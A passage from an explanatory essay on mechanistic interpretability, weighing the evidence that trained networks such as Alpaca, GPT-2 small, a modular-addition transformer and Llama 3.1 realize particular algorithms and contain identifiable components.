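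Linear comparison can also be useful without a proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm by making variants of each network, altering only parts that do not matter for the behaviour. They then measure how well a linear map converts one network's activations into another's. If the two networks share an algorithm, the map should work no better between a network and its own variants than between the two networks. They tested 600 networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks followed six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, language models scored 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within another,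 and 0.13 between the two families.

This is a promising way to test whether networks have something in common at the level of algorithms. But to make the variants, researchers must already know which parts of a network matter for its behaviour, so the method depends on evidence about components and cannot replace it.

### Naturalness and representational content

Another response is to require that the mapping use natural parts or states of the system. The map in the theorem's proof looks highly unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a map natural. Chalmers saw no objective line between natural and unnatural, and the formal theory does not supply one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an abstraction of a network carries over to any invertible re-description of that network. The theory therefore gives no reason to count one set of variables as the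 network's own. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a naturalness requirement must rest on something beyond predicting and controlling the effects of interventions, since even an unnatural map lets us do that.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) offers three more practical safeguards against maps that someone has made complex enough to pass:

- Give each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables.
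- Penalize maps that quietly assume away a causal influence.
- Intervene on several variables at once, to reveal interactions that single interventions miss.

According to the paper, these steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. The theorem's map still passes the first and last tests if we accept its new coordinates, because it gives each variable a separate coordinate and gets every combination of swaps right. Requiring variables to map to groups of the network's original neurons would exclude this map, but would probably also exclude the trained same-or-different network, where researchers found no such groups. In networks that meet the requirement, a match comes closer to identifying components, because the states it describes belong to separate parts. Researchers must still show that these parts contribute to the network's normal behaviour.

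Some philosophers would instead require that a system's states represent the right things before it counts as implementing an algorithm. This helps only if we can establish what a state represents without relying on the algorithm. If a state represents "the first two objects match" merely because it plays the role of B1, then any map that gives some state this role also gives it this content. Requiring the state to carry information about the first two objects doesn't help either, because every coordinate in the theorem's map carries complete information about the input. On a stronger account, what a state represents might depend on what the network learned to use it for. A match between the network and the algorithm would then be more informative, but establishing it would require evidence about how the state arose and what it does in normal operation, as Piccinini's account of functions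 does.

### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to judge an implementation by whether it helps predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can solve the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the state that seemed to represent sameness represents at most sameness among faces. A mapping that depends on a long list of special cases gives us no reason to expect success with arrows.

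Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In their main experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the sentences used to fit the map. When the test used entirely different names, even a complex map could no longer align the algorithm with the random model, which showed that the earlier match was false. With the fully trained model, where a match is plausible, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well.

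However, testing on new inputs does not always help. The objects in the same-or-different task are random lists of numbers, so almost every test item is new, yet non-linear maps still scored over 0.80 on random networks. In the task with three pairs, both rival algorithms passed on new items. These new items come from the same range as the items used to fit the map, and a flexible map can learn a rule that works throughout that range. A stricter test changes the kind of input, as the new names do. Sutter and colleagues did not use the change of names to compare rival algorithms, so we do not know whether it would separate two algorithms that both fit a trained network.

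Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested most directly whether alignments predict behaviour. They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama language model and five tasks, including indirect object identification and judging whether a price lies between two limits. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used linear maps to find its variables in the model, on ordinary inputs that the model handled correctly. They then changed the inputs in ways that should not matter, such as adding typing errors, changing the language or replacing dollars with lira. The model made more mistakes on the changed inputs. For example, rephrasing the indirect object task reduced its accuracy from 98 to 71 per cent.

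The aim was to predict which of the model's answers would be right. The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, takes a variable's activations from the model's run on a new input and writes them into several runs on old inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gives the outputs the algorithm predicts, the new input has probably produced a normal value of the variable, so the method predicts a correct answer. Otherwise, the model has probably failed to apply its usual procedure to the new input.

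Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with other methods, such as using the model's confidence in its answer or training a probe to detect errors. They measured the chance that a method gives a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed settings, and improved the average by about 14 per cent over earlier methods. When they changed the language of the name task, it scored 0.997, against 0.767 for the best confidence measure. When they changed the currency in the price task, it scored 0.856, against 0.631. The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the algorithm. On multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on ordinary inputs, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence.

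These results show that some alignments are useful beyond the data on which researchers found them. They also give evidence about components, because the method predicts what the model does when nobody intervenes. In the copying network, such predictions would be unreliable if they were based on the misleading direction. Suppose that h3, the unit that normally produces the output, received the wrong value on some new kind of input while h1 was still correct. The network would answer wrongly, but swapping the direction through h1 and h2 into an old run would still give the expected output, so the method would predict a correct answer. Success at predicting errors is therefore evidence that the variable lies on the path that normally leads to the answer. This evidence is weaker if the misleading state and the working one always fail together, and it does not identify the units or weights that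 make up the path.

Huang and colleagues also found that variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted errors better, but this relation did not hold as the accuracy approached 1. Some states in early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. These states could well be components, but the model's errors arise elsewhere. When two states score equally well for the same variable, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between them by how well each predicts errors. They used only linear maps, so their results do not show whether a more flexible map that matches equally well would predict errors as accurately.

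## What published results on trained networks establish

Researchers may use very different kinds of experiment to support the claim that a network implements an algorithm. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different causal quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, separates evaluations that test whether a simpler causal model behaves like the network under matched interventions from those that test whether a chosen set of parts supports a behaviour. The first class provides evidence about realization and the second about components, although showing that a part affects a behaviour does not show what the part contributes.

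### A price range in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* gives good evidence of realization but very little about components. The researchers asked Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, to say "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise. The prices were random amounts up to $9.99, and Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers compared four algorithms that always give the right answer. For each one, they learned rotations at seven layers and at every position in the text from the price onwards. The table gives each algorithm's best interchange intervention accuracy at any of these places, and the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

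| What the aligned variables record | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits, as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first algorithm is the second with one variable removed, so it should fit Alpaca if the second does. A score can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes replaces a wrong value with a right one.

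Rotations can overfit in layers as wide as Alpaca's, and the best evidence that this did not happen comes from tests with changed prompts. The researchers learned a rotation with the limits fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The accuracy was 0.94 with the old limits and 0.95 with the new ones. A price of $4.00 is below the old lower limit but above the new one, so a subspace that only recorded whether the price was high or low would have failed. The two-variable alignment also scored 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question, and again when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In a model with random weights, the search reached at most 0.69, hardly better than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and the score fell to zero under the same changes.

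On 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, swaps based on the alignment still gave the predicted output up to 71 per cent of the time. Alpaca may therefore have made the right comparisons on many of these questions and gone wrong later.

These results support the claim that a state of Alpaca realizes the comparison with each limit, at least under linear maps. The state appears around the tenth layer, shortly after the price, and each variable takes up only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions there. But the study doesn't identify the parts that compare the price with the limits or turn the result into an answer. *Interpretability at Scale* says that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. Sutter and colleagues' theorem has since shown that such a score would mean little without a restriction on the map.

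Ablating the aligned subspace while Alpaca answers ordinary questions, for example by holding it at its average value, would be a useful start, but the result could mislead because holding the misleading direction fixed in the copying network also changed the output. A better test would be to find the attention heads and neurons that write to the subspace, give only those parts the outputs they have on the source question, and keep every other part's direct contribution as it is on the base question. If Alpaca still gave the predicted answers, the comparison would be reaching the output through parts that normally carry it. Huang and colleagues' success in predicting errors on a similar price task is indirect evidence that it does, but they studied a different model.

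### The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, started from the model's parts instead. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which moves information from some positions in a text to others. They asked which heads the model uses to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The model scores the right name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time, and the right name's score is 3.56 higher on average.

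They traced the answer backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people. They let this change reach only certain later parts directly, and measured how much the final scores changed. In this way they found 26 heads that fall into seven classes. The main sequence is as follows:

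1. Duplicate token heads detect that John's name occurs twice. Another group, the induction heads, detects this by a different route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence.
3. Name mover heads, which copy whichever name they attend to, therefore attend to Mary rather than John.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance to a behaviour from its causal role, which is the operation it performs, and from the way the roles depend on one another. Showing that a part is relevant doesn't establish its role. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing because it also disrupts circuits downstream, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*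 (2026) similarly argues that even if an attention head matters to the behaviour and contains decodable information, researchers still need a matched intervention before they assign it a role.

Wang and colleagues have good evidence about the role of the name movers. They calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the model's top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also tested what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. Disrupting the S-inhibition heads reduced the score difference. Changing the information about where John's name first occurred had at least 88 per cent of that effect, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8 per cent. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on a position, like a pointer.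 The evidence for how these heads detect the repetition is weaker, and the researchers list several checks they did not have time to make.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name is present but removes the information about which name it is. They applied three criteria:

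- Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model. With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the score difference was 87 per cent of its original size.
- Completeness: knocking out any group of heads should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. This held for random groups and for whole classes, but a search for bad cases found groups for which the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score difference.
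- Minimality: every head in the circuit should matter once some set of other heads is missing. Each did, though some changed the score difference by only about 1 per cent of its original size.

The completeness test shows that the list of components, or the account of how they interact, is missing something important. One reason to expect this is that the model can compensate for damage. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, although removing one may have no visible effect. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which parts further along in a network partly compensated for ablated heads, by an amount that varied with the input.

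The figure of 87 per cent also depends on parts outside the circuit. A transformer has layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, between its layers of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore not a complete mechanism for the task, and the account does not explain what the MLP layers contribute.

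Two heads in the circuit reduce the score of the right name, Mary. They are part of the mechanism that produces the exact score difference, but they don't help the model choose Mary. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

Asiaee has since tested smaller circuits for the same task more rigorously, with error bounds that remain valid even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. The experiments ran GPT-2 small on altered sentences while restoring chosen heads to their states on the original ones. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent of the original score difference, with an uncertainty of about half a percentage point, but three name movers alone recovered 96.4 per cent. The restored states of these heads already encode the right name, so restoring them supplies the answer without the model having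 to compute it. High recovery therefore confirms that the name movers deliver the answer but is poor evidence about the earlier steps.

### Which algorithm the circuit carries out

Wang and colleagues propose a simple algorithm that finds all the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. They tested it on prompts that name John twice and Mary once. When they added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, the model preferred John more often, as the algorithm implies, with the rate rising from 0.7 to 23 per cent. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, though the researchers admit that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

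The prediction doesn't determine what the intermediate variable is. The algorithm removes a repeated name, whereas the heads mostly pass on a position. One could write both versions as causal models, and they would give the same answers on ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues did not align the variables of a causal model with the heads. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* later aligned a variable that records the position of a name, in a layer that contains two of the S-inhibition heads. When the method also learned how many dimensions to use, the aligned subspace was spread much more evenly over the layer's heads. This is better evidence for realization than for a neat division of labour between heads.

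The GPT-2 study therefore gives strong evidence that the main heads are components and good evidence for some of their roles, but only loose evidence for the algorithm. To test realization directly, researchers could swap the complete outputs of the S-inhibition heads between sentences and compare the resulting name with the one each version of the algorithm predicts. For example, the source sentence could have different people, with the giver named first instead of second. The swap should make the model avoid the first name in the base sentence if the heads pass on a position, but should not make it avoid either person there if they pass on a name. The position and name signals have different strengths, so the results might support a version with two variables.

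### Modular addition traced through the weights

In a smaller network, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found evidence for both claims. They trained a transformer with one layer of attention heads and one MLP layer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that the count starts again from 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. From the weights, they worked out the following algorithm:

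1. Place each number on a circle, so that a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Combine the two numbers with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), added up over the five values of w.

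Angles repeat after a full turn, so 150 and 37 are the same point on each circle and the network needs no separate step to subtract 113. The score in step 3 is greatest when c is the right answer. The network needs several circles because a single circle might barely distinguish neighbouring numbers. If all five circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

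Nanda and colleagues checked each step against the weights and activations. Ten directions, two for each circle, reproduce the weights from the MLP layer to the output with an error below 0.55 per cent. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) account for over 90 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity along these directions. Of the 512 neurons in the layer, 433 are well described by a simple formula that involves only one of the circles. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, by only 3 per cent.

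Ablation then showed that the network depends on these directions. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, which suggests that the rest of the layer's activity is mostly noise. Removing them raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than random guessing. This rules out the possibility that the directions contain the right information but the network doesn't use it. The study therefore supports both the claim that states of the MLP layer realize the sine and cosine of the sum and the claim that particular weights and groups of neurons contribute to computing and reading them.

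The network memorized its training examples first and began to answer new ones correctly only much later, a pattern called grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could measure how well the network did using only the five circles. That score improved long before performance on new examples did, so the circuit was forming gradually while the network still got new examples wrong, which its answers alone did not reveal.

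The study removes and replaces parts of the network, but it doesn't swap an angle from one input into another. Suppose an experimenter replaced the angle for one circle in a base input with the angle from a source input, and left the other four alone. The algorithm predicts a score for each of the 113 possible answers, with one wave centred on the source's sum and four on the base's. Comparing those scores with the network's would be a much stricter test than checking which answer scores highest.

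### Similar networks with different algorithms

Nanda and colleagues found much the same algorithm in networks with other depths and other prime numbers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network too, where interventions on the weights confirmed that the circles matter. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that a similar network can do the task in another way, so small transformers do not always learn this algorithm. The paper calls the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

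The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circles but simply averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, in the direction of half the sum of the two angles or exactly opposite. The MLP layer then doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for each possible answer, which in the notation above is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are. If they lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and the circle contributes almost nothing to the answer. Unlike a Clock network, a Pizza network therefore has to rely on its other circles for such pairs. Both networks can be right every time, but they differ in how far the right answer's score exceeds the others.

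*The Clock and the Pizza* lists the MLP layer's outputs for all possible inputs to establish that, in the Pizza algorithm, the layer doubles the angle. This shows what the layer does but not how its neurons do it, so on a mechanistic view the account was a sketch with this part unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* set out to explain that step.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks share one abstract algorithm. This need not contradict the view that their algorithms differ. Both kinds of network compute where a + b lies on several circles, so a description that records only this is true of both. A more detailed description distinguishes them, because the Clock multiplies and the Pizza averages and then doubles.

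### Addition in a large language model

*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. One might have expected modular arithmetic instead, because language models represent months and weekdays in a circle.

The study combines the methods of the earlier cases, using learned alignments to find the subspaces that matter and then examining the neurons that write to them to explain the computation. The model answered questions about months correctly 82 per cent of the time when the step was no longer than a year. Just before the MLP layer at layer 18, swapping the month or the number of months had the predicted effect over 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the month dropped by about 80 points, and the rate for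 swapping the answer soon reached 100 per cent. This suggests that the model combines the month and the number of months at layer 18. The same happened for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

The researchers then moved activations between tasks. When they ran the model on "6+8=" and patched the aligned activations into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, tended to give 14 and sometimes gave 114. These patches from months gave the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, over 60 per cent of the time. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them gave different numbers. An algorithm that used only twelve positions on a circle could not produce this difference. The researchers had learned the alignments separately for each task, so an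 overfitted map would be unlikely to work across tasks.

They looked for components by identifying neurons that write strongly to the aligned subspace for addition. They found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Setting these to zero reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. Zero can be an unnatural value for a neuron, as Wang and colleagues found with attention heads, but this is unlikely to explain the drop to 24 per cent, because zeroing far more neurons had a much smaller effect.

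The neurons also form groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, much like the circles in the modular addition network. Each group writes to directions with the same period. Two neurons encode whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as expected.

There is strong evidence that a state realizes the sum in the addition step and that particular neurons help compute it. The list of neurons is probably incomplete, since most of the errors that remained when only the 28 were active involved two large numbers. The researchers also did not study how the model turns the sum into a month, which is often where it fails. When it gave the wrong month, patching its activations into an addition problem still produced the right sum in 63 per cent of cases. The next experiment would be to trace which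 later heads and neurons use the sum, and then change only the signal they receive from the 28 neurons. If these later heads and neurons do the conversion, changing that signal from 14 to 15 should change the answer from February to March.

### When two networks share an interpretation

*The Clock and the Pizza* shows that findings about one network may not carry over to another, even when both are small and perform the same task. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They say "interpretation" rather than "algorithm" because they hold that the question of equivalence has a sensible answer only relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

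The indirect object task provides a test because other researchers had already traced its circuits in several models. They found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and a different one that was consistent across the Pythia models. In line with these findings, Sun and Toneva measured low similarity between the two families, except in two unexplained cases where a Pythia model resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected.

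Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion. This is reasonable for the algorithm but not for the components that implement it because, as they note, larger models' circuits need more components even when the interpretation stays the same. Someone who wanted to repair the larger model, or predict the effects of damage to it, would still have to find the relevant heads and neurons in that model. Hu and colleagues likewise observe that an algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change.

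Sameness can also hold for only part of what a model does. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or symbol with how it identifies parts of speech. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.48 over all words and symbols, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. This result suggests that the processes have something in common, but it doesn't identify a shared variable or part. Showing a shared variable would require aligning the same variable in both tasks and swapping its values between them, as the Llama study did with sums.

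| Network and task | Does a state realize a variable? | Are the parts components? | Experiment that would add most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, prices | Good evidence with linear maps | Not shown | Patch only the parts that write to the aligned subspace |
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Some evidence, mostly from later work | Strong evidence for the main heads, but the account is incomplete | Swap the S-inhibition heads' outputs and check which name results |
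| Small transformer, modular addition | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, from weights and ablations | Swap the angle for one circle and check all 113 scores |
| Llama 3.1, months and other cycles | Strong evidence for the sum | Strong evidence for the addition step only | Trace the parts that turn the sum into a month |
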